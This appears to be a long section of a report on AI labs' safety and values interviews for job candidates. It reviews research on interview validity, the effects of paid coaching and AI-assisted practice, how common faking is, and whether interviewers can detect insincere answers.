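2. Supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with them. Correcting for this raised the figure to 0.37.
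3. Correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues kept the second step and dropped the third because they couldn't tell which studies needed it. This gave them 0.37. They averaged that with 0.45 from a larger 2014 meta-analysis, weighting each figure by the number of people studied, and got 0.42.

A lab that checks its interview scores against managers' ratings should expect a lower figure than this. The average for structured interviews is 0.32 before any correction, and it would be lower still among people the lab had hired based on those scores.

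### The dispute over the corrections

Under the rule Sackett and colleagues call "conservative estimation", researchers should not correct for range restriction unless they have a sound basis for estimating it. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, argue that this makes the ranking of methods misleading, because it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. For example, Sackett and colleagues' figure for written integrity tests includes a correction for range restriction, while part of the evidence on interviews does not. A gap between two methods might therefore reflect a real difference in how well they predict, different amounts of range restriction, or differences in how the figures were corrected. Bobko and colleagues would correct all methods in the same way and check how much the results depend on the assumptions.

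They also object that the ranking mixes methods with qualities. Mental ability is a quality, whereas an interview is a method that can measure almost anything, including mental ability.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that their rule is much narrower than Bobko and colleagues imply, and that most of the objections are unrelated to it. An earlier exchange concerned the premise behind the rule. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) defended using the older corrections in studies of existing employees. They argued that tests of mental ability predict about equally well in studies of applicants and of employees, so range restriction must be similar in both kinds of study. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett,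 Berry and colleagues (2023) answered with results from a 1984 review, which show the pattern that range restriction would produce. The average correlation for such tests was 0.34 among existing employees and 0.30 among applicants when employers had not used the test to choose them, but 0.26 when they had.

Bobko and colleagues have a good point about the ranking, but a lab deciding whether to structure its interview needs to know only roughly how well structured interviews work. Other plausible corrections in Sackett and colleagues' 2022 paper raised the figure to at most 0.48 for structured interviews and 0.22 for unstructured ones. Much higher estimates exist, such as 0.70 for structured interviews in the 2014 meta-analysis, but that figure depends on the assumption, unsupported by data, that employers in the studies of existing staff had originally hired only 5% of applicants.

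The advantage of structure is open to some doubt. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) challenged it using different corrections for range restriction and unpublished studies. They also noted that in the 1994 meta-analysis, unstructured interviews predicted training performance slightly better than structured ones, at 0.36 against 0.34. Sackett and colleagues' low figure for unstructured interviews, 0.19, rests on 32 studies with about 3,100 people, less than half as many as for structured interviews. Still, Levashina and colleagues count twelve meta-analyses that favor structure. Structure probably helps, though perhaps by less than the difference between 0.42 and 0.19.

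### From job performance to safety

Nearly all these figures are about overall job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. No AI lab appears to have published a study of whether its values interview predicts anything.

Suppose supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.3 with how well people handle real risks. If a structured interview picks up nothing about risk beyond what goes into general performance, its validity for safety would be 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.13. It could be much higher if the questions are about risk and candidates answer honestly, or negative if, for instance, the interview favors people who never delay a launch.

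A structured interview can still ask about the wrong things. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001), in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, analysed 338 ratings from 47 studies and found that structured and unstructured interviews tend to assess different qualities. Structured interviews seem to predict better partly because they concentrate on qualities that matter more for the job. A lab that asked every candidate the same questions about its mission, and scored the answers on a fixed scale, would get more consistent scores for belief in the mission, but it would have no reason to expect those scores to predict anything else with a validity of 0.42.

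For this reason, a lab should care more about validity for particular qualities than about the overall average. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a meta-analysis that takes this approach and covers both task and contextual performance. Contextual performance, which includes voluntarily helping colleagues, is closer to safety judgment, but colleagues who usually welcome such help may not welcome a warning that delays their launch.

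Labs interview applicants, but most of the research is on people who already have the job. In one meta-analysis, validity was about 0.10 lower for both types of question in studies that collected performance data after the interview, often from applicants. Existing staff can draw on their current job when they answer, which makes the link with performance look stronger. Applicants also have more reason to distort their answers.

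### Interviews designed to measure integrity

The research closest to a test of safety interviews is on interviews about integrity, and there is little of it. Levashina and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Hollwitz and Pawlowski as evidence that structured interviews can predict ethical behavior. This is encouraging because acting on a risk despite some personal disadvantage is partly a matter of ethics.

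A later study, *The construct validity of behavior description interviews* (2004), is less encouraging. It examined two interviews for aspiring customer service managers. Candidates' answers to the integrity questions were largely unrelated to their results on established written integrity tests. Statistical analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on the candidate and interviewer than on the qualities the questions were supposed to measure. A lab could easily make the same mistake by averaging "integrity", "humility" and "concern for safety" into a score that mostly reflects how much the interviewer liked the person.

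The interviews may not be the only problem, because written integrity tests are an uncertain standard. Two large meta-analyses estimated the tests' validity for predicting job performance at 0.44 and 0.18, after Sackett and colleagues adjusted one of the estimates, and nobody has explained the difference.

A 2005 study of personality interviews suggests another reason for caution. Experienced interviewers questioned students about traits such as altruism and self-discipline. When the students were told to answer honestly, the interviewers' ratings matched the students' descriptions of themselves fairly well, with a correlation of 0.43 for altruism. When the students were told to answer like job applicants, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

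### Partly scripted interviews about values

Anthropic's interviewers reportedly choose from suggested questions and follow up as they see fit. This flexibility lets them pursue anything odd they hear and lets candidates with unusual careers talk about what they know. Candidates also tend to prefer free conversation. In two studies, they thought less well of the organisation after a structured interview, which matters to a lab competing for staff.

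Unstructured interviews may also reveal more of a candidate's personality. In one study of mock interviews, interviewers' ratings of a candidate's personality correlated at 0.56 with those of a close friend after an unstructured interview, and at 0.43 after a structured one. But another study compared interviewers' ratings with candidates' ratings of themselves, and found a higher correlation for structured interviews (0.37) than for unstructured ones (0.22).

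Perhaps the best argument for loose interviews is that fixed questions leak. Levashina and colleagues warned in 2014 that candidates were posting interview questions online, and that a small, predetermined set would leak most easily. A lab can deal with this and keep its interviews structured by writing several questions for each quality, based on different incidents, and changing them regularly. It would have to check that the questions are equally difficult.

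Follow-up questions are less useful than they seem. Interviewers agree with each other less when they can ask whatever they like, and in a study by Levashina and Campion, follow-up questions increased faking. Participants said afterwards that they had learned from the questions which kinds of answer were important.

Interviewers with more freedom have more opportunity to favor people like themselves. Several large studies of structured interviews found that sharing the interviewer's race or gender had little or no effect on scores. These studies did not test cultural matching, in which interviewers prefer people who share their outlook, tastes or manner. This preference would be hard to detect in a values interview, because the interviewer is supposed to look for people who share the organization's values.

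The closest evidence concerns candidates who flatter interviewers or claim to share their opinions. In structured interviews, these tactics had a small correlation with scores, 0.13. Structure seems to limit the effect of impression management in general. Candidates' verbal tactics correlated with their scores at 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones.

Suppose an interviewer asks two candidates whether the lab was right to release a model. The first says yes and repeats the lab's published reasons. The second says no, points to a test the lab skipped, and explains what result would have changed her mind. She has shown better judgment, but an interviewer who worked on the release may well find the first candidate more thoughtful.

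To prevent this, a lab can score the reasoning separately from the conclusion. A 5 might require candidates to give the strongest evidence against their own view and say what would change their mind, so that people on either side could get full marks. To test the scale, the lab can record some interviews, with the candidates' permission, and have staff who disagree about the release score them independently. If the second candidate does well only with staff who opposed the release, the question is measuring agreement with the scorer.

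## What coaching does to interview answers and scores

A scale that rewards candidates for giving the best evidence against their own view works well until a coach teaches them to give it. Coaching may help the lab as well as the candidate, because people who have practised can explain more clearly what they did. It may also help people pass who will never act as they promised. Research supports both possibilities, and which one a lab should expect depends largely on whether it is trying to measure an ability or a disposition.

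### The market for coaching

In 2026 Bloomberg reported that people who won offers at Anthropic or OpenAI spent an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching. The money buys lists of likely questions, mock interviews, or both. The figure leaves out people who paid and got no offer. It came from the founder of a company that sells interview preparation, who has an interest in making such spending look normal.

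Exponent's *Deconstructing interviews at AI companies* advertises five one-hour mock interviews with written feedback for $999. At that price, $4,600 would pay for about 23 hours of practice. The coach it offers is an engineering manager at eBay. The Anthropic engineers who coach for interviewing.io presumably know the company better. But non-technical staff reportedly run the values round, so most of these engineers have probably been through that interview but never conducted one.

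Aline Lerner, who founded interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars to raise one's salary by $200,000, a remark Mills repeated for Axios. Coaching that costs $4,600 pays for itself within a year, before tax, if it raises the chance of such an offer by 2.3 percentage points. People who want the job mainly for the pay have the most reason to make this calculation, though someone who cares deeply about AI safety might also spend the money.

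Coaches now have a second such interview to prepare people for. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* that in October 2026 OpenAI was piloting a "mission interview" for applicants to its marketing and human resources teams. Someone from outside the hiring team conducts it, and OpenAI wants to learn how candidates think, including how they weigh trade-offs. The company told Forlini that there is no right answer and that it welcomes skepticism and disagreement. That makes the interview harder to prepare for than a quiz, but a coach can still teach someone to name a trade-off, hesitate over it and choose a side.

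Anthropic has relaxed its rules on preparing with AI. In May 2025 it was asking applicants to explain in 200 to 400 words, without AI, why they wanted to work there, because it wanted to judge their own communication skills, Fortune (2025) reported. By July it had dropped the ban, according to a later report by Fortune (2025). Under guidance Anthropic issued that month, applicants write the first draft of their application themselves and may then polish it with Claude. They may also practise answers with Claude, but they may not use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise.

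Anthropic suggests that candidates ask Claude for a study guide to AI safety concepts, the company's research and the behavioral questions they might face. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop interview questions, so the same model may help write a question and prepare candidates for it.

### What coaches teach

Coaching covers very different activities. For example, an engineer who once delayed a product because of a security flaw might spend most of the story on technical background and forget to mention that her manager objected. A coach who asks what the manager said is helping her convey something she really did, so the interviewer will learn more.

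The coach might also tell her which quality the interviewers are scoring. If she knows they want to hear whether she held out against an objection, she will be sure to mention that she did. A candidate who gave way in the same situation will learn from the same advice what to change in their answer.

Some coaching goes further and supplies the answer, such as a position on pausing AI or an anecdote about a launch. A candidate who tells somebody else's anecdote as their own is faking. Borrowed opinions are harder to judge, because most people get their opinions from others, and a candidate who is convinced by an argument for a pause has done nothing dishonest.

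The same seller often offers several of these. Hello Interview's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guide* includes an updated collection of questions that recent candidates reported. IGotAnOffer lists what it believes Anthropic's culture interview assesses, including a "high-trust/low-ego" attitude. Interviewing.io's guide, *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, recommends choosing episodes in which something uncomfortable was at stake, which helps candidates pick a good true story. It also warns that candidates who can't explain why Anthropic puts safety first tend not to get through, and it provides a reading list that would help them do so.

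To its credit, the guide tells candidates to use the reading to form their own view instead of collecting quotations. But it also advises them to plan before the interview how to include their feelings in each example, and interviewers presumably ask about feelings because few people think to rehearse them.

### Evidence that coaching can help

The best case for coaching comes from Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008), in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*. They studied coaching that helps people focus on relevant content and convey it accurately, which they distinguish from teaching people to manipulate their scores. The 146 participants worked in public safety and answered situational questions before a panel. Scores were more valid and more reliable among the coached interviewees than among the uncoached ones.

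This is plausible. An uncoached firefighter may score badly because he misunderstood a question or froze, and the panel would learn little from either about how he fights fires. If coaching prevents these problems, the remaining differences between candidates' scores will more closely reflect how well they would do the job.

However, a comparison like this depends on who gets the coaching. *Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier study by Maurer and his colleagues of candidates for promotion in a large city's police and fire departments. Every candidate received a list of the knowledge, skills and abilities that the interview covered and could attend a two-hour coaching session. Those who attended scored higher than those who declined. But those who chose to attend may already have been keener or better organised, so the coaching may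 not explain the whole difference.

If the participants in the 2008 study also decided for themselves, the higher validity may partly reflect a difference between volunteers and everyone else. The study was also small, with 73 people in each group, so two correlations would have to differ by about 0.3 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Tross and Maurer (2008), in *The effect of coaching interviewees on subsequent interview performance*, assigned 144 people to different amounts of coaching, which avoided the problem of people volunteering for it. Some got only an introduction, others also got awareness training, and the rest got both plus skills training. Everyone then had a structured interview about their past experience. People with more comprehensive coaching received higher ratings, and their knowledge after coaching explained part of the gain.

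This is better evidence that coaching raises scores, but a higher score can come from a clearer account of real experience or from a more skilful exaggeration. Researchers have to compare the scores with something outside the interview to tell which.

### Telling candidates what the interviewers score

Klehe and colleagues examined one ingredient of coaching, telling candidates what qualities the interviewers are looking for. They ran two studies in a training program for German graduates who were applying for jobs or soon would be. Participants paid a small fee and interviewed for an imaginary management trainee job at a car dealer.

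In the larger study, with 269 people, one group received definitions of the three qualities the interview covered: planning, leadership and cooperation. The interviewer also told this group which quality each question was about before asking it. The other group received none of this information. The informed group scored higher on every quality, by half to two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Yet the interview predicted performance in a set of job simulations about equally well in both groups, with average correlations of 0.22 for the informed group and 0.24 for the other.

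On this evidence, a lab could publish its criteria with very little loss, and might even benefit. When participants knew the criteria, their scores on questions about the same quality were more consistent. A statistical analysis could also separate the three qualities, which it could not do when participants had to guess the criteria. This would help a lab that wants to score noticing a hazard separately from acting on it.

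Klehe and colleagues grouped people by when they were available, without random assignment. The informed group had already done somewhat better in the simulations, which took place before the interviews and before anyone told them the criteria. Part of their advantage in the interviews may therefore reflect existing differences between the groups.

The simulations were two group discussions and an exercise in organising and scheduling events. They matter even more because trained observers scored the participants, and people being scored are on their best behavior. The study therefore suggests that after candidates learn the criteria, an interview can still pick up what they are able to do, but it doesn't show how they behave when nobody is assessing them.

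Klehe and colleagues also warn that rankings may become badly distorted when some candidates know the criteria and others do not. They think this is most likely at prominent organisations that attract many applicants and keep the same interview for a long time, because former applicants talk and agencies sell what they learn. Anthropic fits this description well. Klehe and colleagues add that feedback to rejected candidates can spread the criteria, which is one argument for Anthropic's policy of giving none.

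Even without help, some candidates are better than others at guessing the criteria, a skill called the ability to identify criteria. In the uninformed group, participants correctly identified planning in 54% of the questions about it, leadership in 42% and cooperation in 37%. In *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, by Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, this ability correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.29, slightly higher than the 0.24 for interview scores. With only 97 participants, the difference could easily be chance.

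Ingold and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep their criteria secret. If every candidate knows what a question is about, the scores no longer reflect who could have worked it out. A coach who reveals the criteria tells only paying clients, who then appear to have this skill even if they lack it.

It is unclear how this fits with the nearly equal correlations that Klehe and colleagues found. Perhaps revealing the criteria removes a useful difference between candidates but also removes misunderstandings, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In any case, a lab may lose less than other employers by revealing the criteria, because skill at reading what a manager wants can work against safety.

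### Honest answers and answers meant to impress

When candidates try to impress an interviewer, the interview can become better at predicting one kind of conduct and worse at predicting another. For *Tell me sweet little lies* (2019), Buehl, Melchers and colleagues interviewed 111 psychology students at a German university twice, at least ten days apart. The researchers developed 20 questions from critical incidents, covering qualities such as teamwork and persistence, and asked the same questions in both interviews.

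For one interview, the researchers asked students to answer as truthfully as possible. A master's student conducted it in a department kitchen with comfortable chairs, used first names and promised confidentiality. For the other, students dressed formally, met a faculty member in a conference room and tried to come across as the ideal candidate for an attractive master's program. The top 5% of students in this interview would each get €50. Some students had the honest interview first and others second.

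| | Answering honestly | Trying to impress |
|---|---|---|
| Average interview score (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.62 |
| Correlation with grades | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with classmates' ratings of academic performance | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with citizenship behavior | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The average score rose by more than a standard deviation. One earlier experiment had found no improvement, and another had found a gain of about half a standard deviation. Buehl and colleagues suspect that people in the honest groups of those experiments were not entirely honest, which would have hidden some of the effect.

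Ability probably explains the improved prediction of grades. To impress an interviewer, a student has to work out what the question is meant to assess, think of a good answer within seconds and keep it consistent with their other answers. Students who did better on a test of mental ability raised their scores a little more (a correlation of 0.18), as did those who were better at identifying criteria (0.16). Both relationships are weak but in the expected direction. The same abilities help in exams, so an interview that depends more on them should predict grades better.

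Citizenship behavior, another name for contextual performance, depends more on disposition. Students' personality traits accounted for 20% of the variation in interview scores when they answered honestly, but 5% when they tried to impress, which is low enough to be due to chance. Generous and selfish students both know that helping a struggling classmate sounds good, so both will say they would do it when they want to impress. Trying to impress also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.32 to 0.24.

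If the scores follow bell curves, a student in the top half of the honest interview had about a 67% chance of being in the top half for citizenship behavior. For a student in the top half of the other interview, the chance was about 54%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

These results help settle a disagreement between two theories of faking, each of which was right about a different criterion in this study. Salgado's model predicts that faking makes candidates look more alike and so reduces validity. Marcus argues that faking can increase validity, because doing it well takes abilities that are also useful at work.

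### How far the result carries over to labs

The drop from 0.51 to 0.13 is large, but the exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. The participants were students, and nobody's place on a course depended on the outcome. They also rated their own citizenship behavior, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I encourage fellow students when they feel low". A student who sees herself as helpful will say so both in a questionnaire and in an honest interview, whether or not her classmates would agree. The 0.51 is therefore probably higher than it would have been if other people had rated the students. Students also reported their own grades, but in that case the classmates' ratings showed the same pattern.

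The two interviews also had different interviewers. Video recordings showed that the faculty member followed the wording of the questions less closely and nodded encouragingly more often. When Buehl and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the correlations with citizenship behavior barely changed (0.50 and 0.14), but the difference in how well the two interviews predicted grades narrowly lost statistical significance.

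Nobody coached these students, who were only trying to make a good impression, as real applicants do. Most of the loss in predicting citizenship behavior may therefore happen without any coaching. Coaching could make it worse by teaching selfish candidates what a generous answer sounds like, or it could make little difference because they already know.

The students also faked only moderately. Their own ratings of how much they had faked rose from 1.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. More extreme faking may also harm the prediction of ability. Buehl and colleagues mention a study in which a written test of judgment stopped predicting academic success when researchers told students to fake.

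Still, the pattern should worry a lab. Reporting a hazard differs from cheering up a classmate, but both are voluntary and depend on what a person is inclined to do. If an interviewer shows candidates the logs of a test run and asks what is wrong, even someone eager to impress has to find the fault, so the answer remains informative. But if the interviewer then asks whether they would stop the run against their manager's wishes, everyone who wants the job can say yes, whether or not they would do it.

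The findings also make Klehe and Latham's results with MBA students less encouraging, since the conditions there were closer to Buehl's kitchen than to an interview for a job at Anthropic.

Few candidates need a coach to be dishonest in an interview. In a survey that Buehl and colleagues cite, 81% of job applicants admitted to telling at least one lie in their last interview. Other research they cite found that people who score low on integrity, honesty and humility fake more than others. A coach's ready-made stories will therefore probably appeal most to the people a lab would least like to hire, and interviewers are poor at detecting faked answers.

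### How coaching changes who gets through

A modest gain in score can greatly increase a candidate's chance of reaching a cut-off. Suppose a lab sets a pass mark that 20% of uncoached candidates reach, and coaching adds half a standard deviation to a candidate's score, roughly what participants gained when Klehe and colleagues told them the criteria. If scores follow a bell curve, about 37% of coached candidates would pass.

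When places are limited, coaching some candidates lowers the chances of the others. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places and 30 of them have been coached. More than 20 would reach the old pass mark, so the lab has to raise it. Each coached candidate then has about a 30% chance of a place. Each uncoached candidate has about a 16% chance, down from 20%, although their answers are as good as before.

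A lab could be treating applicants unfairly and never notice, even if it checked interview scores against later performance. If coached and uncoached candidates are equally likely to have the quality the lab wants, coaching in this example would lower the interview's validity only from 0.42 to about 0.41, because it adds only about 5% to the variance of the scores.

If the people who buy coaching are worse candidates on average, the lab loses as well. Suppose they average half a standard deviation below the rest on the quality. At a validity of 0.42, they would normally score about 0.2 standard deviations lower at interview. With coaching they would score about 0.3 higher, so the weaker group would outscore the stronger one. Nobody knows whether people who pay for coaching are better or worse at handling risks than those who don't.

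### Coaching for integrity tests

Coaching probably distorts answers most when a question's purpose is obvious. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (1996) compared two written tests that employers can use to screen for honesty. An overt test has direct questions about matters such as theft, while a covert test is used to infer integrity from questions whose purpose isn't obvious.

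Everyone in the experiment took both tests, along with a measure of intelligence. Some participants just answered the questions, some tried to look good without coaching, and the rest were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. Coached participants got simple rules for answering and advice on how to avoid high scores on the scales that flag suspicious answers.

Trying to look good without help raised participants' scores on the overt test somewhat, and coaching raised them much further. Neither appeared to raise scores on the covert test. Among participants who faked or were coached, scores on both tests tended to rise with intelligence, so tests meant to measure character partly measured ability, as happened with Buehl's students.

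Anthropic's question about its stock going to zero resembles an overt test because its subject is obvious. The coaching in the experiment was little more than a few rules, and a candidate can learn as much from a forum post.

Asking covert questions instead would be harder in an interview than on a written test. A written test can disguise its purpose with dozens of dull items, but an interview has time for perhaps ten questions, and the candidates know that the lab cares about safety. A covert question also has to measure the right thing. No coach would know what to recommend for a question about hobbies, but the answers probably wouldn't show how a candidate handles a failed test.

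### Practice with AI and the price of advice

All of these experiments took place before candidates could rehearse with a capable chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence of what such practice does. Claude can do much of what a human coach does in a mock interview, asking questions and criticising the answers for as long as the candidate likes, at little or no cost. If Tross and Maurer's results carry over, candidates who practise this way should get higher ratings, and those who could not afford a coach have the most to gain.

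The same tool makes faking easier. A candidate who has never opposed a launch can ask it for a convincing account of opposing one, then practise answering follow-up questions. Anthropic forbids candidates from using Claude to invent experiences, but it can hardly check what they rehearse at home with another company's chatbot.

The one advantage paid coaches still have over a chatbot is recent inside knowledge of what a particular lab asks and what its interviewers like to hear. Candidates with a friend at the lab may get this for free. Candidates with neither money nor contacts have to guess, though they may be equally careful engineers.

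A lab can reduce the unfairness by giving every candidate the information and practice that coaches sell. It could publish the qualities it scores, along with a sample question and examples of a strong and a weak answer. It could also offer everyone a free practice session, as the police and fire departments did. Ingold and colleagues would object that the lab would then learn less about who can work out the criteria unaided. But this loss should be small for questions that test ability, because a candidate who knows that the logs contain a fault still has to find it.

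Publishing the criteria is riskier for questions about what candidates are willing to do, because insincere candidates can learn what to promise. But candidates who can pay for coaching probably already know what to promise, so keeping the criteria secret mainly disadvantages everyone else.

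## Trying to tell a sincere answer from a performed one

In experiments, interviewers recognise made-up answers only slightly more often than they would by guessing, so a lab has little reason to expect its interviewers to notice when coached candidates make promises they don't mean. Most attempts to discourage faking have also done little when researchers tested them.

### How often candidates fake

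Faking in job interviews is common, but most of it is mild. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) developed a questionnaire from job seekers' accounts, interview handbooks and earlier research, and found four main types of faking. In one of their studies, 85 undergraduates filled in the questionnaire within 24 hours of a real job interview. The examples below are invented, but the percentages are theirs.

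| Type of faking | Example at an AI lab | Students who did it at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| Slight image creation (exaggerating or tailoring real experience) | Saying "I led the safety review" after attending two of its meetings | 95% |
| Extensive image creation (inventing or borrowing experience) | Telling a colleague's story of opposing a launch as one's own | 80% |
| Image protection (hiding or disguising something bad) | Leaving out an ignored warning when asked about past mistakes | 86% |
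| Ingratiation (insincere agreement or praise) | Claiming to share the lab's fears about advanced AI | 95% |

The students averaged only 1.6 for extensive image creation on a scale from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"), so most of the 80% can't have done much of it. About a third had passed off someone else's experience as their own. In the mock interviews described in the University of Guelph's *U of G Research Shows Most People Lie in Job Interviews* (2015), lies also tended to be exaggerations.

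Ingratiation had the highest average, at 2.6. This is a problem for a lab that interviews people about their values, because ingratiation includes pretending to share the interviewer's opinions, which 95% of the students admitted doing to some extent.

Inventing experience seemed to help students get past the first interview. Levashina and Campion estimated that a student who invented no experience in a first-round interview had a 31% chance of another interview or a job offer, compared with 77% for a similar student who invented a little. These figures are very rough because the study had only 85 students, and confident talkers may be both more willing to invent things and better at interviews. But employers were clearly not weeding out the students who made things up.

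### Whether interviewers can spot it

Reinhard and his colleagues filmed 14 volunteers truthfully describing a job they had held and then pretending to have held another. They showed the clips online to 352 people, who judged which were true and were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Jarrett reported in *Experienced job interviewers are no better than novices at spotting lying candidates* (2013) that the 46 viewers who had conducted between 21 and 1,000 real interviews were more suspicious than the 214 students who had never conducted one, but no more accurate.

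Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants tell an invented story, and an interviewer correctly judges 52% of the liars and 52% of the honest people. The interviewer would flag 104 liars and 384 honest people, so a flagged applicant would have a 21% chance of being a liar, compared with 20% for applicants overall. If the lab rejected everyone flagged, it would lose nearly half of its honest applicants, and 19% of those left would still be liars.

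The viewers might have done better if they had been able to ask questions. But the volunteers had invented whole jobs. An engineer who worked on a launch and invents only her objection to it has much less to make up, so her lie may be harder to spot.

Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2015), in *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview*, ran five experiments in which 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices tried to identify candidates' tactics as they watched videos. They were better at spotting honest tactics than deceptive ones, and experience again made no difference. They detected between 12% and 19% of the faking, according to *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a later paper on how to prevent it. (This is the share of individual tactics that they noticed, so it isn't comparable with the 52%.)

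Interviewers' suspicions also affected how they rated candidates. An interviewer who thinks a candidate is faking may lower the score, but since these suspicions are so often wrong, many of the lowered scores will go to honest people. After studying real job interviews, Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014), in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*, warned that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through applicants.

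A lab would also struggle to pick out employees who are good at detecting performed answers. *Individual Differences Predicting Impression Management Detection in Job Interviews* (Roulin, 2016), a study of 250 people, found that neither mental ability nor social sensitivity independently predicted this skill. Trusting people with high mental ability did better, while trusting people with low mental ability did worst. This suggests that a lab would gain nothing by choosing cynical employees for the task.

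Another encouraging result comes from a study described in the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, in which people embellished their qualifications for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them as highly as candidates who described the same qualifications earnestly, while human evaluators who saw the videos generally marked the embellishers down. But the embellishers were, in the researcher's words, "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". Overdone answers are easier to recognise, and a coach would presumably tell candidates to tone them down.

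### Warning candidates not to fake

Since interviewers can't reliably catch faking, researchers have tried to deter it. Law, Bourdage and O'Neill (2016), in *To Fake or Not to Fake*, had 173 students interview for an imaginary job selling insurance and offered $50 to each of the three best candidates. Some students got no warning. Others heard that the interview contained questions that could measure honesty, that honesty was the right thing to do, or that the interview could measure honesty and only honest candidates could win the prize.

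Only the simple warning about measuring honesty had a significant effect. Students who heard it reported less exaggeration than unwarned students (1.6 against 1.8 on a five-point scale) and less invention (1.3 against 1.5). These differences are small, and they were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons. The researchers tested only for a reduction in faking. With a standard test, which allows for a change in either direction, only the drop in invention would be significant. Oddly, the warning had no significant effect when the researchers added a reward for honesty.

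Later results are worse. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* surveyed 148 people about what would stop them answering dishonestly, then tested the most promising suggestions in three experiments. Two of these used warnings. One group heard that the employer would check a recording of their answers for patterns typical of dishonesty, and another that an algorithm would analyse their voice and gestures.

In the first experiment, 213 people imagined themselves in a video interview and said how they would behave. Their intention to fake averaged 2.3 out of 5 whether or not they had read a warning. In the second, 102 people did practice video interviews, and those who heard a warning reported slightly more faking than those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from warnings, and even the unwarned group reported very little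 faking, so a warning had little to prevent.

Warnings may also make an employer less attractive to people. In the imagined interview, the employer's attractiveness rating fell from about 4.5 to 3.7 out of 5 when there was a warning, but the practice interviews showed no such effect.

An AI lab has a further reason not to warn candidates that interviewers can identify dishonest answers. The warning is untrue, as *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* (Bill, Melchers and colleagues, 2020) points out, and a company that wants employees to tell it unwelcome truths shouldn't begin by bluffing them.

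### Choosing the interviewer and the type of question

Many people in the survey for *Thou Shalt not Lie!* wrote that a friendly interviewer would keep them honest. The researchers tested this in their third experiment by asking 229 people to imagine either a warm, attentive interviewer or a rude one. The interviewer's manner made no difference to how much people intended to fake. Those who imagined the friendly interviewer did like the employer much more, so a lab still has good reason to use friendly interviewers.

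The choice of interviewer may also affect how much candidates fake. In a survey the paper describes, recent applicants reported more insincere flattery and agreement when the interviewer was their future supervisor. It therefore seems sensible that OpenAI uses someone from outside the hiring team for its mission interview. Adding more interviewers did not reduce faking in the same survey.

The evidence on question types conflicts. Levashina and Campion gave 151 students practice interviews and found somewhat more faking with situational questions than with behavioral ones (1.8 against 1.6 on the five-point scale). Students exaggerated and ingratiated themselves more with situational questions, but invented experience about equally often with both types. In the survey, however, applicants reported less faking in interviews that included situational questions. A lab has better reasons than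 the risk of faking for choosing between the two types, such as which part of safety judgment it wants to measure.

### Asking for more, and asking for facts

Follow-up questions, a natural way to check a doubtful story, increased all four types of faking in Levashina and Campion's practice interviews (1.9 overall with them, 1.5 without). The interviewers used general prompts such as "Could you please elaborate?", and someone who has run out of true things to say may respond by inventing something.

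This is one study of students, but it should worry labs that use follow-up questions to judge sincerity. Suppose a candidate says she opposed a launch at her last company. If the interviewer asks whether that was hard, she will realise that it should have been, and can describe a sleepless night whether or not she had one.

It is more useful to ask for facts that somebody could check:

- When was the launch due, and did it go ahead?
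- Who had the authority to delay it?
- What did you tell that person, and did you put it in writing?
- Who else was in the room?

These questions might also prompt a candidate to invent things, and Levashina and Campion call for research on whether some kinds of follow-up can avoid this. But unlike an invented feeling, an invented meeting can be contradicted by someone who would have been there.

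The interviewer should not try to judge sincerity from the answers alone. Liars tend to give fewer details that others could verify, but the difference is small. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) calculate from earlier results that judging by this cue is about 60% accurate. Counting details would also penalise honest candidates who forget dates, or who come from a rival lab and cannot discuss an unreleased model without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

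Asking checkable questions doesn't seem to deter faking either. The third experiment in *Thou Shalt not Lie!* also compared an interview about qualifications, promotions and measurable successes with one about strengths, weaknesses and plans. People's intention to fake was about the same in both. Nobody had told them that the employer would check their answers, but even a warning may not help much. In three studies of imagined interviews, Bill and colleagues warned people that the employer might verify their answers with referees. The warning slightly reduced the intention to fake in one study and had no significant effect in the other two.

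Factual questions are therefore useful mainly because the lab can check the answers after the interview. If it never does, a candidate who invents four convincing facts will look better than an honest one who remembers two.

### Hesitant answers and polished ones

Companies that sell interview preparation, such as interviewing.io, often warn candidates against sounding rehearsed. If Anthropic's interviewers do prefer messy answers, they are treating fluency as a sign of insincerity, which the research gives them little reason to do.

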